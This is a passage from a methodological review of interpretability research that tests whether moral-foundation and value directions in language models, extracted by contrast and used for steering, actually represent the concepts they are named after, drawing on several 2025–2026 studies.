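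Comparing the keyword pairs with the vignettes in OLMo-2 7B gives part of a real multitrait-multimethod matrix. Directions for the same foundation had an average cosine of 0.16 between the pairs and the vignettes. Directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 within the pairs and 0.42 to 0.62 within the vignettes, depending on the layer. As in the invented example, the material seems to affect the direction more than the concept does.

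These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the material. Noise from the small set of vignettes lowers the agreement across materials. Within each material, all the directions are computed by subtracting the same neutral baseline, which raises the agreement between foundations. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high cosines within the vignettes to the small sample, but independent noise would lower them. The shared baseline is a more likely cause.

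The study also does not include cosines between directions for different foundations built from different materials. These would show whether the 0.16 reflects particular foundations or only a shared component such as unpleasantness.

Reblitz-Richardson's moral dilemmas allow a better comparison. Each of 15 sets puts two foundations in conflict, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller (care against authority). On average, 9.1 percent of the squared length of a dilemma direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its own two foundations, compared with 3.9 percent for planes of two other foundations. The 95 percent interval for the gap was 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so some information about particular foundations carries over from plain statements to narratives. That information could be shared vocabulary, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both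 the dilemmas and the pairs, and a dilemma about loyalty is likely to contain words that also occur in the loyalty pairs.

On the dilemmas, the foundation directions ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90 percent of pairs, but the probes' original thresholds did hardly better than chance for authority and loyalty, because scores shift when the kind of text changes. Counting moral texts, as opposed to ranking them, therefore requires labelled examples of the new kind to set a threshold.

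### From vignettes to Reddit posts

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested directions against human labels on natural text. For each foundation, the researchers computed a direction as the average activation on vignettes about moral violations minus the average on vignettes about breaches of social norms. They then used the directions to score posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, keeping only posts to which annotators had assigned a single label with high confidence.

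Separation is how far the scores of posts about a foundation would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the control posts, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When the two distributions have the same shape, this is the difference between their means in standard deviations. Across seven base models, the median separation was highest for authority (0.39) and lowest for loyalty (0.24), with care, fairness and sanctity in between. The highest single value was 0.71, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B.

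These differences are small, with an AUROC of 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty. If the scores are normally distributed and the groups are equally large, the best possible threshold would classify 58 percent of posts correctly for authority and 55 percent for loyalty. Even for the best result, it would classify only about 64 percent correctly.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same posts to choose a layer and to report its result. For each model and foundation, they chose the layer with the greatest separation among those where the moral posts scored higher than the control posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower in 33 percent of cases across layers and foundations, compared with 4 percent in the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning also increased separation for care by 0.35 in that model, but it reduced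 separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Evidence for a direction in one version of a model therefore may not apply to another version.

The labels are much more predictable than these results suggest. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which included labelled Reddit comments, Mformer reached an AUROC of .83 to .85, while similarity to seed words reached only .51 to .59. The vignette directions score closer to the seed words than to Mformer, even though they were tested on an easier selection of posts. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different control texts and Mformer was trained on thousands of labelled examples. But it indicates that the posts contain information the directions miss.

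*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* doesn't report the same measure for held-out vignettes, so we can't calculate how much performance drops from vignettes to Reddit posts. Several differences between them could cause a drop. A vignette is one sentence about an act that someone witnesses, usually starting with "You see", whereas a Reddit post may argue, joke or quote someone. The vignettes show violations, whereas posts can also express a moral concern through praise, such as praise for loyal friends. Reading only the last token could also contribute, because a vignette usually ends with the act it describes, but a post may not end with its moral content.

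The control posts also make the result harder to interpret. The study describes them both as "Social Norm" posts and as "non-moral" posts. If they are about breaches of etiquette, separating them from moral posts is good evidence that the directions distinguish morality from a related concept. If they are about something unrelated to norms, the directions might be detecting emotion or topic.

The researchers also built directions between pairs of foundations, which is a more direct test of whether the foundations are distinct. Sanctity was the easiest to separate from the others in 12 of 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sanctity and authority had a separation of 0.82. But loyalty and authority had separations of only 0.06 to 0.27 across the 14 models, so the directions between them hardly distinguish the two. This weak separation resembles the high correlations between foundations in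 DDR scores.

Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, although the theory usually groups fairness with care. Reblitz-Richardson's directions show a similar pattern at the middle layer, though the difference is small (a cosine of 0.29 with authority and 0.26 with care). The vignettes may contribute to this result in the Reddit study, since people's ratings of some fairness vignettes varied with their ratings of the authority ones.

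*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* interprets its results as support for several distinct moral foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. But loyalty and authority nearly overlap, which is evidence against this interpretation for at least one pair. Separable directions are also weak evidence against a harm-based theory, because texts about different kinds of harm could differ in topic. Sanctity violations often involve bodies, food or sex, and a model would separate such texts from texts about teachers and bosses even if it represented only one kind of wrong.

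### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Inconsistent labels limit how strongly a direction can correlate with them. If two coders' ratings of the same texts correlate at ρ and differ only because of independent errors, a perfect measure of the construct would correlate at √ρ with one coder's ratings. For ρ = .30, this limit is .55.

Averaging several coders raises it. The reliability of an average over m coders is

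mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For five coders with ρ = .30, the average rating has a reliability of .68, so a direction can correlate with it at up to .83. A direction can also correlate more strongly with one coder than a second coder does, because a perfect measure would correlate with a single coder at .55, while two coders correlate with each other at only .30.

Disagreement about moral foundations is hard to reduce with training. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) compared students who coded political news with about two and a half hours of training and homework a week to coders who completed a single online session of about an hour. Traditional coding had rather low reliability, and more detailed training made little difference. Quick, intuitive judgments from a large group had acceptable agreement.

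Weber and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, most of which reported much higher agreement, often above .7. They suspect that some of this agreement came from practices that made the labels less valid. Coders who discuss examples every week may learn to apply the same conventions without getting closer to how ordinary readers understand the text. A direction that matched such labels would reflect those conventions too.

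Agreement scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. In one study of children's television, agreement was perfect for fairness and loyalty, but the score was 0 for authority and purity because at least one coder had marked those two as absent everywhere. A score of 0 for a rare foundation may therefore be a poor measure of how well people recognise it.

Label noise can't plausibly explain the weak results on Reddit. With groups of equal size, a separation of 0.39 corresponds to a correlation of about .19 between scores and labels. A perfect direction would correlate that weakly only if the labels had a reliability of about .04 (.19 squared), which is implausible because the researchers selected posts with confident annotations. This selection raises the highest correlation a direction can reach and removes ambiguous cases, so results on ordinary posts would probably be worse.

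These formulas treat all disagreement between raters as error, but some raters disagree because they have different concepts. If liberals see only disobedience in a text where conservatives see a violation of authority, the average rating describes neither group. Correlating the direction with each group's ratings separately would show which group's concept the direction is closer to.

### Comparing 20 directions with a circle of values

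Researchers can test whether a set of directions has the relations that a theory predicts, instead of comparing one direction with one set of labels. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction with directions for 20 values.

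Abootorabi and colleagues started most of their examples from an argument that annotators had labelled with the values behind it. A language model wrote a value-neutral answer to the same question, and they derived each direction from the contrast between the arguments and the answers. All 20 directions could therefore contain the difference between human and machine writing. To remove shared content like this, they subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one before computing cosines.

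Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the predicted similarity of two values that are k steps apart is

cos(k × 18°)

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarities over all 190 pairs of values:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.50 |
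| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Raw activations, no contrast | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Three methods optimised on answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The methods in the last row adjust a vector until the model prefers the value-aligned answer, and Abootorabi and colleagues argue that these methods find shortcuts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the resulting vectors made the model choose the right answer 6 to 10 percentage points more often, compared with 12 for the difference in means. A vector can evidently change answers without being related to other vectors as expected. But the correlations near zero could also come from noise. To distinguish noise from shortcuts, we would need the cosine between vectors optimised for the same value on separate samples.

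The reported p-value for the highest correlation, below 10⁻¹³, is far too small because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent. Each value belongs to 19 pairs, so one unusual direction affects all 19. A better test would shuffle the 20 values around the circle many times and count how often the correlation reached 0.51. The correlation might well remain significant, but with a larger p-value.

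Similarity between the words for these values could produce part of the circle. In 8 of the 20 neighbouring pairs, both values are versions of the same broader value, such as "security: personal" and "security: societal". Texts about them are likely to share topics and vocabulary, so a general-purpose text embedding might also place them close together, even without representing which values motivate people or conflict.

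Abootorabi and colleagues reworded every question and answer and recomputed the directions. The correlation for the difference in means stayed at 0.46 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.49 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the result doesn't depend on the exact wording. But a good paraphrase keeps the topic and replaces words with others of similar meaning, such as "caring" with "compassionate", so this check can't rule out an explanation based on word meaning.

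Their comparison with raw activations doesn't settle this either, because those activations come from the last token of a multiple-choice prompt, which may represent the answer format more than the argument. The comparison still needs a baseline from a separate text embedding, with neutral answers and the overall average subtracted in the same way. If that baseline also reached a correlation of about 0.5, the circle would be a property of the texts that any good representation of their meaning could recover. Another useful test would leave out close neighbours and check whether opposing values have lower cosines than unrelated ones, since shared vocabulary is less likely to explain that difference.

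The labels may also contribute to the circularity. The main source has 9,324 arguments but yielded 25,517 examples, because annotators could assign several values to one argument. If compatible values often occur together, the texts for one value also express its neighbours, and their directions will be similar. Abootorabi and colleagues tested a sample that favoured arguments with a single label, which made up about half of the examples. The correlation for the difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for raw activations fell too, and they attribute part of the drop to the changed sample. But reducing the overlap between labels would also lower both figures, so we can't tell from this drop which explanation is right.

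Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with moral foundations, using six categories that split fairness into equality and proportionality. With the difference in means, pairs of foundations that the theory groups together had cosines about 0.10 higher than pairs from different groups. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, which didn't find the theory's grouping. The categories may explain part of the conflict, since this version puts equality with care but proportionality with authority, and a combined fairness category could fall between the two groups. The evidence for the grouping is also weak. Six foundations can be divided into groups of two and four in only 15 ways, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of about .07 in a test that shuffled the groups.

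If the circle also holds for behaviour, adding a direction for one value should make the model choose answers that fit neighbouring values more often and answers that fit opposing values less often. Abootorabi and colleagues grouped the effects by distance on the circle, after removing differences in how strongly each value steers and how easily each one changes. For the methods based on contrasts, the rank correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the methods optimised on answers, it was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen3.5-9B and negative in Llama-3.1-8B.

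This is better evidence than the cosines alone because it concerns what the model does. However, the test questions come from the same labelled arguments, so overlapping labels could also make neighbouring values respond together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the optimised vectors raised accuracy on their own values by only 6 to 8 points, compared with 18 for the difference in means, so their effects on other values were probably also weaker and noisier.

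## Checking what steering along a direction changes

Steering can test whether a direction affects what the model does, which correlations with labels can't. But successful steering is weak evidence about what the direction means. A vector that only makes a model use words like "loyal" and "betray" more often will raise any score that counts those words, and probably also a judge's ratings of how loyal the text sounds.

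### Designing a steering test

A better measure is a choice whose options contain no moral vocabulary. For example, Tom tells Ann that he is applying for another job and asks her not to mention it. Their boss then asks Ann whether anyone is leaving. The model chooses between the loyal answer, "Not that I've heard", and "Tom is". The researcher records how steering changes the probability of each answer, and lists the loyal answer first in half of the items so that a preference for the first option cancels out.

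The researcher should count moral keywords separately, in text the model writes freely. If steering makes the keywords more common but doesn't change the model's choices, the vector mostly affects vocabulary.

Two kinds of comparison vector help interpret a change in the choices. Random vectors of the same length show how much any push of that size disturbs the model. If the concept vector were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors only 1 time in 20. A keyword vector is built from sentences that contain the keywords without the concept, such as "The word 'betrayed' has eight letters" and "The word 'greeted' has seven letters". If it changes the choices as much as the concept vector does, we have no reason to attribute the change to the concept.

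In the earlier invented example, the keyword vector is (3, 0) and the vector built from keyword pairs is (3, 1). Suppose the model's choice depends only on the second dimension. Then steering with the keyword vector has no effect on the choice, while steering with (3, 1) has the same effect as steering with the pure concept vector (0, 1). So (3, 1) passes the steering test even though it was a bad probe.

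The researcher should also apply both signs. If s(α) is the score at strength α, we can split the effect into two parts:

reversing part = [s(+α) − s(−α)] / 2

common part = [s(+α) + s(−α)] / 2 − s(0)

The reversing part of the effect flips when the researcher pushes the opposite way along the direction, as the effect of a concept should. The common part is the same for both pushes, so it often reflects damage to the model's answers. Testing several strengths is necessary because nearly any effect looks linear when the push is small, and large pushes can make the text incoherent.

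Finally, the researcher needs to measure what else changes, including the other foundations, sentiment and fluency. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered two models on bias, harmful requests and false statements, then measured ten other behaviours, including answers to 750 moral dilemmas. The side effects depended on the combination of model, method and target, and some were severe. As a basic check, Siu and colleagues usually rejected directions that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Side effects also help determine whether a direction should be called moral. The small effect of removing the moral category direction was informative only because Liga and colleagues also measured non-moral preferences.

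### A loyalty vector from one pair

*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* tested the vector from the pair of Norwegian sentences about loyalty and betrayal. The questionnaire has six items per foundation, each answered from 1 to 6, so scores range from 6 to 36. The researchers computed each answer as an average of the six digits, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. They added 5 times the vector at layer 15, or subtracted it. The table shows the scores for Gemma 4-E4B and the two parts of the effect:

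| Foundation | No steering | Toward loyalty | Toward betrayal | Reversing part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | −1.45 | −6.25 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | −1.40 | −6.40 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | +2.35 | +3.35 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | +2.50 | +5.80 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | +2.15 | +3.75 |

Steering toward loyalty raised loyalty scores by 5.7 points, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Steering toward betrayal should have lowered loyalty scores, but raised them by 1.0.

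For every foundation, the common part is larger than the reversing part. The scores averaged over the two signs are between 27.5 and 28.5 for all five foundations, so the vector mostly made the model answer every item in about the same way. The reversing part is more meaningful, since it raises loyalty, authority and purity and lowers care and fairness. But it raises the first three almost equally, so it isn't specific to loyalty.

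Some spillover would be reasonable, because people who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on authority and purity. Based on the correlations among the study's 1,282 Norwegian respondents, we would expect someone who scores 5.7 points higher on loyalty to score about 3.7 points higher on authority, 4.0 on purity and 1.9 on care. The model's authority score rose by more than twice the expected amount, and its care score fell by 7.7 points.

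Two other single-pair vectors did even worse. One, which contrasted caring about vulnerable people and fairness with not caring, lowered Gemma's care score by 6.1 and raised purity by 6.9. The other was supposed to raise loyalty, authority and purity, but it lowered all three slightly and care by 17.6. In two Qwen models, the loyalty vector left the five foundation scores within 0.13 points of one another.

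A summary score can hide such failures. The study also measured how far each profile was from the average Norwegian's, and steering Gemma toward betrayal reduced this distance from 5.42 to 1.87. The betrayal vector had mostly flattened the answers, but the smaller distance alone could be misread as a sign that the model's morals had become more typically Norwegian.

The experiment is good evidence that these vectors don't isolate the foundations they are named after, but weak evidence about whether any vector could. Prompts describing a person with the relevant values moved the same models' scores strongly in the expected direction, so the models could distinguish the two groups of foundations.

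A single pair also gives a very noisy vector. The earlier noise estimates imply that two vectors, each built from a single example, would have an expected cosine of only 0.09 for stories and 0.03 for short moral sentences. Another pair of sentences about loyalty could easily have given a nearly unrelated vector.

The researchers steered at only one layer, and they chose the steering strength using NorMistral-7B, which had failed their attention check. They also didn't confirm that the paired sentences were equally positive. They didn't compare the results with random vectors, so we can't tell how much of the flattening any vector of that length would have caused.

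### Directions from hundreds of vignettes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a much stronger design, steering 14 models with the vignette direction for each foundation. The researchers pushed activations both ways along each direction, by 5, 10 and 20 percent of the typical activation length, and measured the models' answers to a newer moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose roughly in a straight line from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one.

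However, 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers tested every layer and reported the one with the steepest rise among those where the line was nearly straight and sloped upward. With such small pushes, many random vectors would also produce nearly straight lines, and about half of these would slope upward. If a model's layers behaved like five independent attempts, a random vector could pass in up to 97 percent of cases (1 − 1/32), which is also the share that passed here. Comparing the size of the effect with that of random vectors chosen in the same way would be more informative.

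The effects are larger in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. At the highest steering strength, the reported slopes correspond to changes of about 0.52 and 0.28 points on a five-point scale for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.03 and 0.08 for the base versions.

Steering did little damage to general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. This check can't show whether steering damaged the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, because that model scored 26 percent without steering, about the same as guessing among four options. Both combinations that failed the steering test also involved this model, so reading answers from token probabilities may not suit it.

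The main experiment scored each direction only on its matching foundation, so we don't know whether the care direction also raised authority scores, as the Norwegian loyalty vector did. A vector that only made a model choose higher numbers could have been mistaken for any of the five foundation directions.

A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers steered models along a direction from authority to care and gave them Schwartz's questionnaire on human values, centring the answers to cancel any general preference for high numbers. According to moral psychology, this steering should raise values such as universalism and lower values such as conformity. Each of six predicted changes appeared in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. By chance, a given change would appear in at least 11 models about 3 percent of the time and in at least 10 about 9 percent of the time. However, the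 14 models include related versions, and two of the six outcomes are composites that overlap with the others, so the results are not fully independent.

This is moderate evidence that the direction affects more than one questionnaire. But both questionnaires describe values in words, so vocabulary could still explain the result. Steering toward care should also have made models describe themselves as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did. Six described themselves as less liberal, and four didn't change.

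The researchers also steered four models with the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction. This had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 cases. Some of the features near the moral directions seem only loosely related to morality. One feature near an authority direction responds to job titles containing "assistant", and one near a care direction responds to descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food. If features like these contribute to successful steering, the success doesn't confirm that they represent authority or care.

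### Why different vectors can steer equally well

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector. For small pushes, the effect of a vector v on the model's output is approximately

change in output = αJv

Here J is a matrix that describes how sensitive each output is to each dimension of the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

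J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector gives another vector with the same effect. For example, if an output depends only on the first of two dimensions, steering with (1, 0) or (1, 5) changes it equally.

The theorem assumes that the model's functions are smooth, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. It also assumes that J has a null space, meaning that at least one direction has no effect. The proof covers only the linear approximation, so it doesn't establish that the vectors remain equivalent when steering is strong.

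The proof also has a gap, because J is different for each prompt. Two vectors are equivalent under Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition only if they have the same effect on every prompt, so v₀ would have to have no effect on any prompt. In the example, another prompt might have an output that depends only on the second dimension. Then (1, 0) would do nothing and (1, 5) would have a large effect.

To estimate how many directions are ineffective, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations varied substantially in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions in any model. A direction in which activations vary little could also still affect the output strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between how much activations vary in a direction and how much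 that direction affects the output.

They then tested steering directly in two models. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed a vector as the difference in means from 50 pairs, then added random perpendicular vectors to it. Classifiers scored the resulting texts for the trait. Adding the perpendicular vectors changed these scores by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below the 0.2 limit they had chosen for a negligible effect. Another version of the work, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that the altered vectors kept 95 to 100 percent of the original effect.

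However, when the perpendicular vector was as long as the original, adding it moved the model's raw next-token scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the original steering had. The perpendicular vectors clearly changed the outputs, but mostly in ways that the trait classifiers didn't measure.

High dimensionality can explain why two quite different steering vectors change a trait score by almost the same amount, even without a null space. Suppose the score rises fastest along some direction g. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with g. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with g, adding a random perpendicular vector of equal length changes its effect by about 5 percent. The combined vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the original, and half of its squared length comes from the random vector, which hardly affects the score.

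Even this weaker claim undermines steering as evidence of what a direction means. Measuring more behaviours should help, because fewer vectors will fit all of them.

Some of the other evidence for equivalence is less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each difference in means with the direction of greatest variation in the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but steering with either gave similar scores. They take this as a striking case of equivalence, but largely opposite vectors should push sentiment in opposite directions, so a simpler explanation is that neither changed it much. Similar scores are evidence that two vectors steer equally well only if both have been shown to change the output.

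When researchers fit a vector to a model's behaviour, as with the value vectors optimised on answers, many vectors can fit equally well, so the one they get may be partly arbitrary. A difference in means doesn't have this problem, because the pairs, model and layer determine it completely. But successful steering still doesn't show that the vector represents loyalty, since many vectors with other content would have steered the model too. Using the vectors to score texts can help distinguish them, because two that steer alike may still give different scores.

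### Unreliable effects and uncertain features

Braun and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem. The vectors from their seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and all had a positive average effect across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about assistant behaviour. But steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent between sets, so a vector with a positive average effect can still make the desired answer less likely on half the questions in a set.

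Steering worked better when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and the vector clearly separated positive from negative examples. Keyword pairs probably meet both conditions easily, because the same type of word recurs in every pair. Consistent pairs can therefore predict that steering will work, but they are not evidence that it works through the moral concept.

Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors with sparse autoencoder features for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. If a vector represents a concept, its 20 strongest features should often include the feature for that concept. They included it at most 0.4 percent of the time, not significantly above chance for any of four methods at five layers. Vectors fitted by gradient training changed behaviour the most but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors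 computed analytically overlapped more with features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax.

This is a reason not to infer meaning from behaviour, but only if the features are correct. A concept may be spread over many features, or its feature may have the wrong label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that a label based on the texts that activate a feature most may describe when the feature is active instead of what it causes. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it can be negative along a feature, whereas autoencoders normally allow only positive weights. *AxBench* (2025), the source of many of Shukla's concepts, found that simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders. A mismatch could therefore mean that the vector, the feature, or both are wrong.

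### Separating logical validity from plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies two concepts that are easier to define than moral ones. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and a conclusion is plausible here if it is true in the real world. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has an implausible conclusion. The study used 1,280 arguments covering all four combinations of valid or invalid argument and plausible or implausible conclusion.

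Models confused validity with plausibility. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B was right about 99 percent of the time when the two agreed, but only 64 percent of the time when they conflicted. Bertolazzi and colleagues call this gap of 35 percentage points the content effect.

They computed a direction for validity and another for plausibility, each as a difference in means. In their two main models, the cosine between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, while the validity direction's cosines with two control directions were between −0.17 and 0.13. Across ten models, those with a higher cosine between validity and plausibility tended to show a larger content effect.

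The plausibility vector could also change judgments of validity. In nine of the ten models, steering with one concept's vector in at least one layer flipped more than 75 percent of the answers about the other concept. A researcher who mislabeled the plausibility vector as a validity vector could therefore have reported a successful steering test. Part of the effect may come from the vectors promoting particular answer words. They are taken from the last token before the answer and work best in late layers, so a vector that promotes "true" may also promote "valid", which has a similar meaning.

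To separate validity from plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on plausibility questions from the average on validity questions. Adding 1.5 times this vector reduced the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.07, while average accuracy hardly changed (from 81.6 to 82.2 percent). These figures imply that accuracy rose from 64 to 79 percent on arguments whose validity and plausibility conflict, but fell from 99 to 86 percent on the others. The intervention made the model's errors depend less on plausibility without making it much better at logic.

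In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.21 to 0.04. Accuracy reportedly rose from 86.54 to 96.70 percent, but the second figure may be a copying error, because it is also the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers chose the strength and layer by how well they worked, so the improvements may be somewhat smaller on new arguments. The vector also contrasts two tasks rather than two concepts, and may work partly by clarifying which question the model should answer.

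A researcher could run the same kind of test on a moral direction and valence. The items would include pleasant wrongs, such as a charming guest talking a widow out of her savings over champagne, and unpleasant acts that aren't wrong, such as a surgeon amputating a leg to save a patient. The gap in accuracy between these and the ordinary cases measures how much valence affects the model's moral judgments. If u is a valence direction of length 1, the researcher can then remove it from the moral direction v:

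v′ = v − (v · u)u

If v and u have a cosine of 0.6, v′ keeps 80 percent of the length of v. The researcher can rescale v′ to the length of v, then steer with each of v, v′ and a valence vector of the same length. If v′ still changes judgments of the champagne and surgery cases in the expected way, valence along u can't fully explain the effect. If only v and the valence vector work, the effect of v probably came from valence.
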